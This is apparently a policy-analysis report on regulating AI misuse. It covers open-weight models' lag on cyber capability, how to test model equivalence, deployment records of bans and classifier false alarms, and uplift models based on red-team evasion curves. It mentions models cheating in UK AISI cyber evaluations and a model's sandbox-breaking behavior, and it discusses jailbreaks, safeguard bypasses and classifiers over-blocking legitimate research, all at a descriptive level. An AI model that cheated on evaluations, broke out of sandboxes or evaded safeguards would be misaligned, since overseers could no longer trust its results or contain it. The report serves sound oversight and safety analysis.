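The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding which earlier closed model performed about as well as a new open-weight one. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, where GLM-5.2 (released in June) matched Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February). The seven-month figure comes from long simulated attacks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 (released the previous November). UK AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It also says it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it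 did not tune its setup for them.

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on whether the lag is measured by first success or by reliability. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed the same attack in one of ten attempts, according to the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had announced that it would release the model's parameters that month. Measured by first success, the lag was about three months. The lag in reliability was longer, because two leading closed models succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts.

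In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cyber, as Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. Epoch's method differs from UK AISI's, so the two results don't show that the gap widened after July.

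The lag seems shorter for general ability. Epoch AI reported an average of four months for early 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. A regulator concerned with cyberattacks should use the cyber figures, but nobody should assume they also apply to biology.

### How long a restriction has effect

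Restricting a closed model can protect the public only until open-weight models catch up. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model of equal cyber ability would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. October was probably too early, because that month GLM-5.3 still scored below even Mythos Preview, which came out in April.

An order against a closed model should therefore have a review date. The order burdens lawful users for as long as it lasts, but most of its benefit ends once attackers can download an equally good model. The regulator's own delays also reduce the benefit, since a two-month investigation uses up a third of a six-month lag. Rules that apply only to closed models likewise lose most of their benefit once open models catch up. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports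 that the White House's voluntary review of models for cyber risk has so far left out open ones.

A few months of delay can still help if defenders use the time. UK AISI calls the lag "preparation time", when defenders can use the best closed models to repair systems before attackers get similar help without safeguards. Defenders may need to work quickly. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release.

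Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the delay prevented a disaster. He argues that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview and that more than a month later there was little public evidence of major harm. He thinks releasing Mythos Preview with open weights in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden jump in risk. He was less confident by the end of October, after a wave of serious security flaws came to light. The lack of visible harm is also weak evidence about what an April release would have done, because by the autumn defenders had had half a year to use closed models to find and fix flaws. If that work helped, the delay was part of the reason so little harm was seen.

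A lag in months also doesn't measure how much more dangerous the closed models are. UK AISI's hardest simulated network has stronger security than the 32-step one and no planted route in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, launched in July, never did. When abilities jump like this, a six-month delay keeps much more capability from attackers than it would when progress is slow.

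### Testing whether another model is as good

Anthropic's retests support its narrow claim that other public models could find the flaws from the Amazon demonstration. The broader claim that those models are as good as a bypassed Fable 5 would require a test that starts with a different list of flaws.

Testing models only on flaws that one model has already found biases the comparison against the others. Suppose models A and B each have a 50% chance of finding any one of 40 flaws in a single run. A finds 20. A tester then gives B those 20 flaws, and B finds about ten. B looks half as good as A, but A would also find only about ten of them in a second run. This selection effect also biased Anthropic's comparison against the models it compared with Fable 5, so their results are somewhat more impressive than they look.

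Choosing easy flaws has the opposite effect. Suppose a program contains 60 easy flaws and 40 hard ones. A finds all the easy flaws and half the hard ones, while B finds only the easy ones. A therefore finds 80% of the program's flaws and B finds 60%, but in a test on five easy flaws, both find all five. Anthropic's retests on the simple flaws in the Amazon report could have hidden such a difference.

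Testers should fix the list of flaws before any model runs and include flaws of varying difficulty. Moussouris, writing for Luta Security, says that Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Planted flaws make a better test because a model may have read about the known ones in training. Testers should also check how each model reached its answers. In *Updates on AISI's work*, UK AISI reports that it found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

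Each model should be tested with the same computing budget, since UK AISI has found that raising that budget changes how capable a model appears. But the same amount of text can cost far more with one model than with another. One long simulated attack cost UK AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and would cost an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro at its developer's prices. An attacker could therefore make about 70 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. A fair report would compare the models both at equal computing and at equal cost.

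Repeated runs are necessary because a claim that a model "can find" something may mean that it succeeds once in ten attempts or every time. Even ten runs per model may be too few. In ten runs each, Kimi K3 succeeded once and one closed model succeeded six times, but this difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The testers must also count false findings. A program that labels every line of code as flawed will find every flaw, but an attacker would still have to sort the real flaws from the false ones. For this reason, Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a jailbreak a lower score for capability gain if an expert has to pick out the answers that work. Including some code without flaws in the test would make false findings easier to measure.

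Finally, a claim that one model is "as good as" another needs a margin. Suppose a regulator treats two models as equal if the better one finds at most 10 percentage points more of the flaws. If both truly find about 60%, the test needs roughly 300 flaws for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger gap. It needs fewer if the models tend to find and miss the same flaws. A model that finds five flaws out of five could still have a true rate as low as 55% on similar flaws.

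The margin should also allow for differences between test setups. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's assessment and 24% in a later assessment by UK AISI and CAISI. The ranking of models may also change with the task. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, but in CAISI's tests on a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview scored 65.6%. A regulator should therefore ask for a comparison on each kind of attack it worries about.

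Anthropic names the models it compared with Fable 5 but doesn't report the number of runs, the computing budgets or the number of false findings. Publishing these figures would be a small burden on the company and would make its narrow claim much easier to check.

### Small additions that accumulate

The main objection to using marginal risk is that total risk can grow without limit while every release adds only a little. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the existing risk by less than 10%. Ten releases that each raise it by 9% would multiply the total by about 2.4, even though every developer truthfully reported a small increase. Developers who choose the riskiest rival as their baseline make this worse.

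When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it argued that the model might add only a little biological risk, because another open-weight model already scored about as well. That may have been correct, but gpt-oss then became part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison.

If two models give equal help, neither poses any marginal risk while the other remains available, but withdrawing both removes that help. A regulator should therefore also consider measures that cover all comparable models. EU law gives this approach some support. In *Hartlauer* (2009), a case about Austrian dental clinics, the Court of Justice held that a restriction is appropriate only if it genuinely pursues its aim in a consistent and systematic manner.

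The *International AI Safety Report* recommends that companies or regulators set a stable threshold for tolerable risk, then compare marginal risk with it. It adds that stronger defenses can keep marginal risk low even as models improve. A stable threshold is the right approach in principle, but nobody has yet measured total risk well enough to apply one very precisely.

A baseline fixed at a past date is easier to use than a current one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 compares the help a model gives with biological and chemical weapons to the help available from 2021 tools, so a rival's new model can't raise the baseline. But over time, the 2021 tools stop representing an attacker's real alternatives. By 2030 a model might far exceed the 2021 baseline, even though withdrawing it would change nothing because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. A regulator can use the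 fixed baseline to decide whether models of this kind need strong safeguards, and a current baseline to decide whether withdrawing one model would help.

The regulator could also set a cumulative limit. If it allowed total risk in the example to rise by at most 50%, it could approve four releases but not the fifth. This stops the drift, but the fifth developer could fairly complain that its model adds no more risk than the first did. The regulator could respond by tightening the conditions on all five models.

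### Comparison clauses in the EU code and company frameworks

The EU's code of practice allows comparisons mainly with models that have already passed a safety assessment. A developer can have lighter duties and be exempt from outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, or have passed the full assessment. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards, and have no reasonable grounds to believe that model's risk is unacceptable.

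To qualify as similarly safe, the new model must not create materially different ways to cause harm. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, within a negligible margin of error, and must have no known differences that would foreseeably increase risk. Developers must add a safety margin for uncertainty.

These conditions address much of the objection about accumulating risk, because a developer can't choose the most dangerous rival model as its reference. It usually can't choose a rival's closed model, because it lacks the necessary inside knowledge. The requirement for a full assessment also seems to prevent a chain in which each new model qualifies by its similarity to the last. But models released before the code can serve as references without that assessment, so the code depends on developers noticing when an old model was riskier than people thought.

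Company frameworks leave more room for rivals to lower the standard. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, but this condition still allows OpenAI to weaken them if the rival weakens its own.

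Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar clause. If a rival reached the same danger level without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to separate what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its measures protect society effectively only if other developers provide similar protection.

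Meta's framework of the same month includes the comparison in its definition of unacceptable risk, which depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. Read literally, this definition would never cover the model of the second developer to reach a dangerous ability, because the first has already made the ability available.

The baseline for a safeguard can also change over time. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 treats finding a flaw as low-risk if other models can already find it, so the policy will permit more as open-weight models improve. That is reasonable for a closed model, because the company can tighten the classifier again if it has misjudged the baseline. A developer that releases open weights can't correct such a mistake, so Tse and colleagues recommend more cautious capability limits for open-weight models.

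## Records from deployed systems: blocked misuse and false alarms

A regulator can't learn from tests before release how many people will try to misuse a model, or how much legitimate work its safeguards will block. Once the model is in use, its developer has logs of real requests, a list of banned accounts, reports of bypasses from outsiders, and the dates when it fixed its safeguards. These records describe actual users, but the developer can count only the misuse it notices.

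### Misuse that developers detect

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, extortion, surveillance and fraud. The only case that involved a Fable or Mythos model was an attempt at distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). But the public had access to Fable 5 for only about 65 days of that period. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable or novel, so nobody can calculate a rate of misuse from them.

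Counts of banned accounts are much larger but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million bans for the first half of 2026, and an earlier edition (2026) gives 1.45 million for the previous six months. The eightfold rise could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or a few operators who open accounts in bulk. The totals also include every kind of policy violation, such as using Claude from a country that Anthropic doesn't serve. In a separate analysis of cyberattacks, Anthropic examined 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026, but it chose them because it had enough detail about them.

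The number of accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people involved. Anthropic attributes one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba, while a single account run by a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers. OpenAI (2025) counts networks instead, and reported disrupting more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025. The companies' totals can't be compared until they agree on what to count.

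The most important omission from these records is misuse that nobody detected. Anthropic observes that users who openly state bad intentions are often unsophisticated, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless people. Providers don't store the conversations of customers who have zero data retention, and one platform for virologists used such a service to hide its content. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation, so each company's logs would cover only part of it.

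A ban also doesn't always end the misuse. The platform's operator regained access within days of a ban in May 2026. Another user used Claude to help build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help, but the system runs on local models and remained in use.

The September report is useful partly because it describes failures. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the purpose was less obvious. In two other cases, researchers in state-supported programs worked on venoms and toxins, and the biology classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic had designed it to do so, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. A safeguard can therefore meet a specification that leaves a dangerous gap.

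In a more reassuring case, classifiers limited a researcher working on bird flu to two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help. The company is judging its own product, but no test before release could have produced this example.

### Reported bypasses and repair times

Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, when it announced Fable 5's return. Reports from outsiders can correct a developer's view of its own safeguards, but the number of reports depends on how many people look and what the developer pays. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, but this statement does not cover less severe jailbreaks.

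The Amazon bypass shows why repair times need to be defined carefully. Eighteen days passed between the export order and the announcement of the new classifier, but Amazon had told Anthropic about the bypass before the order, so the repair took longer. The public was exposed for much less time, because the model was offline for nearly all of those 18 days. To judge the danger, a regulator needs to know how long a working bypass was available to the public and whether anyone used it. The developer may be able to find out whether anyone did by searching its logs for the same technique.

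### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly flags 0.4% of legitimate ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are malicious and the classifier catches 99 of them. It also flags about 40,000 legitimate requests. That is about 400 false alarms for each malicious request caught, so a flagged request has about a 0.25% chance of being malicious.

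This result depends on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are malicious. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches and *f* the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are real = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

At a base rate of one misuse attempt in 100,000 requests, raising the detection rate *d* from 99% to 100% hardly changes the number of false alarms per real case. Cutting the false-alarm rate *f* from 0.4% to 0.05% reduces it to about 50. With the original classifier and a base rate of one in 1,000, there would be only about four false alarms per real case. Developers don't know the true base rate, and it is hard to measure. If it were one in 100,000, a person who checked 100,000 random requests would have a 37% chance of finding no misuse.

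A single flag may therefore justify sending a request to a weaker model, but it is poor grounds for closing an account or calling the police. Several flags on one account are better evidence of misuse, but less so if the user is a virologist, whose ordinary work may trigger the classifier every day.

Appeals give a rough idea of how often bans are wrong. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, or 10.6% of the appeals, up from 3.3% in the previous half-year. The reversals were about 0.4% of all bans, but this probably understates the errors, because most banned people never appealed. Applying the 10.6% rate to every ban would give 1.2 million wrongful bans, which is probably too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal.

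### Measured false alarm rates

Cunningham and colleagues report a 0.05% refusal rate for their production classifiers. They measured it on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025, when the classifiers flagged requests without blocking them. The figure includes any real misuse that was flagged, although Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The difference is tiny if misuse is as rare as one request in 100,000, but people would have to check a sample of the flagged requests to confirm that misuse is that rare.

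Anthropic's post also describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%. However, the paper's comparison table lists 0.073% for the version of the older system that the researchers retested, and the drop from that rate is only about a third. Two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

Fable 5's safeguards blocked far more. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledged that the company had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. An unsigned outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave the model 120 academic multiple-choice questions, 15 in each of eight subjects.

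| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120 questions. The overall rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary traffic, because the tester chose how many questions to ask in each subject. The differences between subjects are more informative. The classifier would have made the model almost useless to a biology teacher, but a philosopher might never have noticed it. An average over all users would hide this difference, so a regulator should ask for false alarm rates by subject and profession.

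The zero for computer security is weak evidence because, with only 15 questions, the true rate could be as high as 18%, and exam questions differ from practical security work. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team, complaining that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Anthropic has since confirmed part of the complaint, saying in its July account of the cyber safeguards that it still blocks "a large fraction" of the low-risk security requests that it would mostly like to allow.

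Later versions of Fable block fewer requests. The August update reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, though virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. How many requests the model still blocks depends on the earlier rate as well as the percentage cut. An 85% cut leaves 1.5% of requests blocked if the old rate was 10%, but 0.15% if it was 1%.

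### Moving the threshold

A classifier scores each request and blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work. In an invented example, 1,000 of 100 million requests are malicious.

| Setting | Malicious requests caught | False alarm rate | Malicious requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.05% | 200 | 50,000 |
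| Moderate | 95% | 0.15% | 50 | 150,000 |
| Strict | 99% | 0.4% | 10 | 400,000 |
| Very strict | 99.9% | 4% | 1 | 4,000,000 |

Moving from the lenient to the moderate setting blocks about 670 more legitimate requests for each additional malicious one caught, while moving from strict to very strict blocks 400,000 more. The second change might still be worthwhile if the malicious requests concerned a pandemic virus, but hardly if they concerned routine phishing. These incremental ratios matter more than the averages in the balancing step of proportionality, because a regulator usually has to decide whether to demand a stricter setting than the current one.

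A regulator can't judge a high block rate without the false alarm rate. The strict and very strict settings both block at least 99% of misuse, but one imposes ten times the burden of the other, and a program that refuses every request would block 100%. Anthropic gave a 99% figure for the Amazon technique but didn't say how much more harmless coding work the new classifier blocks. Both rates should come from the same version of the classifier at the same threshold, as they do in the study by Cunningham and colleagues.

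Developers can also improve the classifier itself, which may reduce both kinds of error. For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the rules on permitted biology and retrained the classifier. It says the new version still generally blocks harmful requests and dual-use research. Without knowing what share of harmful requests each version missed, outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a more lenient one.

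### The cost to legitimate users

The burden of a false alarm depends on what the system does after it blocks a request. In most of Anthropic's products, a blocked Fable 5 request goes to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer, though it may be worse. In the unsigned test, which used Anthropic's coding tool, each block produced an error message instead, and the tester warned that one error could halt a longer automated job.

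A developer's complaint records undercount false alarms when safeguards are hidden, because users can't appeal a block they don't know about. Fable 5, for example, launched with hidden restrictions on requests about developing advanced AI models. After complaints, Anthropic apologized and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restrictions visible.

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris makes the broadest case that restrictions harm defenders. She argues that no one can remove the ability shown in the Amazon report without making the model worse at repairing flaws. According to Kahn (2026), she accepted that the bypass was easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She also cites the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. In 2013 its members added controls on "intrusion software"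 so broad that they also covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Moussouris was among the experts who later negotiated exemptions for defensive work.

The Wassenaar example supports her claim that broad rules also restrict defenders, but it doesn't measure how much the Fable 5 restrictions reduced protection. Estimating that would require counting the flaws that defenders repaired late or never because they lacked the model.

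Her further claim, that restricting the models does nothing to impede attackers, is too strong if it includes safeguards. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up because the safeguards had degraded the results. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, expecting weaker safeguards. The safeguards protected Fable, but they also diverted the attacker to other models.

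### Vetted access

A developer can reduce the burden on professionals without loosening the safeguards for everyone. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers security workers less restrictive classifiers in three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants must prove who they are, describe their work and meet security requirements, and Anthropic aims to respond within seven business days. It reviews every applicant for Specialized Access with the US government. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organizations can also apply for Mythos through a similar program for the life sciences.

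Vetting works partly by changing the base rate. Suppose security professionals account for three-quarters of the false alarms in the earlier example. If they move to a vetted program and almost no attackers get in with them, the public classifier produces about 100 false alarms for each real case instead of 400, and still catches 99% of the misuse.

These programs have drawbacks. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, and organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers may be refused. Participants generally have to let Anthropic retain and monitor their data. Vetting the customer also doesn't guarantee who uses the account. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a stolen access key for about three weeks. The program will require members of the Defense tier to stop using this type of key by December 15, 2026, and to adopt phishing-resistant logins.

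For the necessity step of proportionality, vetted access is an obvious alternative to suspension, at least when a developer can already verify its customers. To judge whether it is a real option, a regulator needs the number of applications, the reasons for refusals and the waiting times. A program that takes months to admit a small hospital's security team does little to reduce the burden on that team.

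### What the absence of incidents proves

Developers may argue that a model is safe because nobody is known to have caused serious harm with it. The strength of this argument depends on how often such harm would occur if the model were dangerous, and how likely anyone would be to notice it.

The argument can be strong for fraud. If a model contributed to 1,000 frauds a month and investigators had a 1% chance of learning of each one, they would learn of about ten a month. The chance that they would learn of none in a given month is about 0.004%. A few months with no known cases would therefore be good evidence against fraud on that scale.

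Fraud can be missed when reviewers look only at individual conversations. In April 2026, Anthropic found a network of dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The apps advertised their service as fully human, but each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so no single exchange revealed the deception. Complaints from victims and payment records could reveal such a scheme, but victims seldom know which model they were talking to. Without a way to trace complaints back to models, a clean record is weaker evidence even for fraud.

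A clean record is weak evidence that a model won't contribute to a rare catastrophe. Suppose officials don't know whether a model will contribute to a catastrophic attack once in ten years or once in 1,000 years. A year without an attack has a probability of 90% in the first case and 99.9% in the second, so it barely shifts the odds between them. Establishing a rate below one per century with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without an attack, by the rule of three. A biological attack could also take years to prepare, so the misuse might already have happened.

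The same rule applies to Anthropic's report, which includes no cases of malicious use of Fable 5 over 65 days. Even if the company detects every case, that record is compatible with up to 17 cases a year. If it detects one case in ten, the limit is about 170 a year.

Officials could get earlier warning by tracking more frequent events, such as how many credible weapons projects seek help from a model and how many get past its safeguards. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have served military purposes. A search like this can show whether the people described in a threat model exist and what they ask for, but it doesn't give the probability of an attack.

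### Records a regulator could demand

A regulator could ask for these records at modest cost, because a well-run developer already needs most of them:

- the number of requests and blocks, by subject, model version and threshold;
- samples of blocked and allowed requests, with labels from independent experts;
- bans, appeals and reversals, by type of violation, with linked accounts grouped together;
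- the dates on which the developer received, confirmed and repaired each reported bypass, and any earlier use found in the logs;
- applications, refusals and waiting times for vetted access.

An auditor could check these figures by sending the deployed model a mix of known harmful and harmless requests from ordinary accounts, without telling the developer which requests to expect. This would test both how often the safeguards miss misuse and how often they flag harmless requests. To find missed misuse in user traffic, the auditor should sample more heavily from requests that scored just below the flagging threshold, since a purely random sample would contain almost no misuse. The auditor would then need to weight each result to correct for the uneven sampling.

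Comparing the results of two detection methods can also give an estimate of how many malicious operations both missed. Suppose one method finds 60 operations, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. If the methods work independently, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30, or 100. Together they found 80, so about 20 remain undetected. The true number is probably higher, because a careful attacker who evades one method is more likely to evade the other.

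Privacy limits what an auditor can check. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, notes that users of Fable must accept 30 days of data retention. If the developer then deletes the data, an auditor who arrives two months after an incident will have no conversations to examine. Keeping all conversations longer would reduce the privacy of millions of innocent people. A better rule would have the developer keep flagged cases and a small random sample under strict access controls, but this would still miss customers with zero data retention.

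Officials can use incident reports, which some American states now require or soon will, to correct estimates made before release. Suppose a developer predicts that outsiders will find two universal jailbreaks a year, and they find five in the first six months. If the prediction were right, the chance of finding at least five in that time would be only 0.4%. An official who gives the prediction the same weight as one year of observation would revise the rate to (2 + 5) / (1 + 0.5), or about 4.7 a year. The official should also check whether a new bounty had attracted more searchers, because that might have increased the number of reports even if the safeguards had not changed.

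Testers can also use the records to correct a threat model. A test in which one person with one account asks one model for help would miss much of what Anthropic found in 2026, including resellers, stolen keys and operators who returned after a ban. Testers could include these conditions in the next evaluation, and regulators could require them to do so.

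## Risk models that combine effort with uplift

To estimate how many attacks a safeguard prevents, a regulator needs to know the search time, how long attackers will persist, and how much the AI model would help them once they got through. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) combines these quantities in an "uplift model", which estimates how much extra damage releasing a safeguarded AI model would cause each year. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that connecting a safeguard's measured strength to a level of risk lets developers set a threshold for that strength and base release decisions on it.

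### Evasion cost curves

The calculation starts with a red team. Threat experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to the harm, and each tester tries to get the safeguarded model to answer them. A grader scores every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unsafeguarded model's answer). Plotting each tester's fulfilled requests against the time spent gives an evasion cost curve for that tester.

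Most of the expert tests and bounties described earlier provide only one point on such a curve, the time to a universal jailbreak. The full curve also shows whether each new answer takes as much effort as the last, or whether the rest take little effort once a tester has found a method that works.

Testing every safeguard at once would be impractical because testers would spend most of their time replacing closed accounts. The developer instead leaves their accounts open, tells them when they would have lost one, and adds a time penalty. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust that time for illegal methods that testers can't use. If a tester would have lost ten accounts and replacing each takes two days, the developer adds 20 days to that tester's curve.

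The attacker in this threat model is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Clymer and colleagues want the test to overstate what such a person could do, so they would hire skilled testers, pay them well for success, let them take the requests in any order, and give them money to buy jailbreaks on black markets. The testers should own no shares in the developer, since a failed test could delay a release.

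### The equations

The uplift model uses the following quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Expert judgment |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt | Expert judgment |
| t | Time an attacker invests in an attempt | Varies between attackers |
| f(t) | How common each value of t is among attackers | Expert judgment |
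| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t without the AI model | Expert judgment |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unsafeguarded model | Expert judgment and capability tests |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with the safeguarded model | Calculated |
| r | Number of harmful requests fulfilled so far | Varies during an attempt |
| Q | Requests an attacker makes per day with the unsafeguarded model | Expert judgment and capability tests |
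| E(r) | Total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests fulfilled | Red team |
| R | Expected damage a year | Calculated |
| U | Uplift, the damage a year that releasing the model adds | Calculated |

Expected damage without the model, and with the safeguarded model, is

R(none) = aD ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(post) = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt.

Each integral is an average. It takes the chance of success after each amount of time and weights it by the share of attackers who invest that much. The uplift is the difference:

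U = R(post) − R(none).

The red team's results enter through one more equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

With the unsafeguarded model, an attacker needs r/Q days to make r requests. With the safeguarded model, the attacker needs E(r) extra days to make the same progress. For example, an attacker who makes two requests a day and wants 30 answers needs 15 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 15 days, the attacker's chance of success after 30 days with the safeguarded model equals the chance after 15 days with the unsafeguarded one.

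### A worked example

Suppose there are ten attempts a year. Half the attackers spend 30 days working on their attempt and the other half spend 120. Without the model, their chances of success are 0% and 1%, respectively. With the unsafeguarded model, each 30 days of work adds one percentage point to the chance of success, starting from zero, so the chances are 1% and 4%. The safeguards double the time an attacker needs, which cuts these chances to 0.5% and 2%.

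The expected number of successes a year is then

- without the model: 10 × (½ × 0% + ½ × 1%) = 0.05;
- with the unsafeguarded model: 10 × (½ × 1% + ½ × 4%) = 0.25;
- with the safeguarded model: 10 × (½ × 0.5% + ½ × 2%) = 0.125.

The unsafeguarded model would add 0.20 successes a year and the safeguarded one adds 0.075, so the safeguards remove 62.5% of the uplift. If each success does $1 billion of damage, U is $75 million a year.

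The paper's equation for R(none) mistakenly uses p_pre, the curve for the unsafeguarded model, where the paper's own definitions require p_none. In the example, the equation as printed would give an uplift of 0.125 − 0.25, or −0.125, which would wrongly imply that releasing the model prevented attacks.

### Which inputs drive the result

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most.

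| Change to the example | Successes without the model | Unsafeguarded | Safeguarded | Remaining uplift | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 62.5% |
| 20 attempts a year | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 62.5% |
| Nine in ten attackers invest only 30 days | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.065 | 0.055 | 54% |
| 120-day attackers succeed 2% of the time without the model | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 83% |
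| Safeguards triple the time needed | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.033 | 83% |
| Evasion takes 20 days once, then everything works | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.183 | 0.133 | 33% |
| Evasion takes one day once, then everything works | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.247 | 0.197 | 2% |
| A universal jailbreak is public, so evasion takes no time | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0% |

The number of attempts and the damage per success scale the uplift but don't affect the share that safeguards remove. If experts' estimates of both could be ten times too high or too low, the uplift in the example could be anywhere from $750,000 to $7.5 billion a year, but the share removed would still be 62.5%. The calculation is therefore much more useful for comparing two safeguards than for deciding whether either keeps risk below a fixed amount.

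The uplift is also sensitive to the success rate without the model. Raising that rate from 1% to 2% for the patient attackers cuts the remaining uplift by two-thirds, because U is a small difference between two larger numbers. Few experts could say with confidence which rate is right.

The shape of the evasion cost curve matters as much as its height. If an attacker with 120 days can find a universal jailbreak in one day, the safeguards remove only about 2% of the uplift. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours to find such a jailbreak in GPT-5.5. If novices were as quick and faced no other obstacles, the safeguards would hardly reduce the risk. If novices needed 20 days, the safeguards would remove a third of the uplift. How much the safeguards reduce risk can therefore depend on how much longer novices take than experts, which is unknown.

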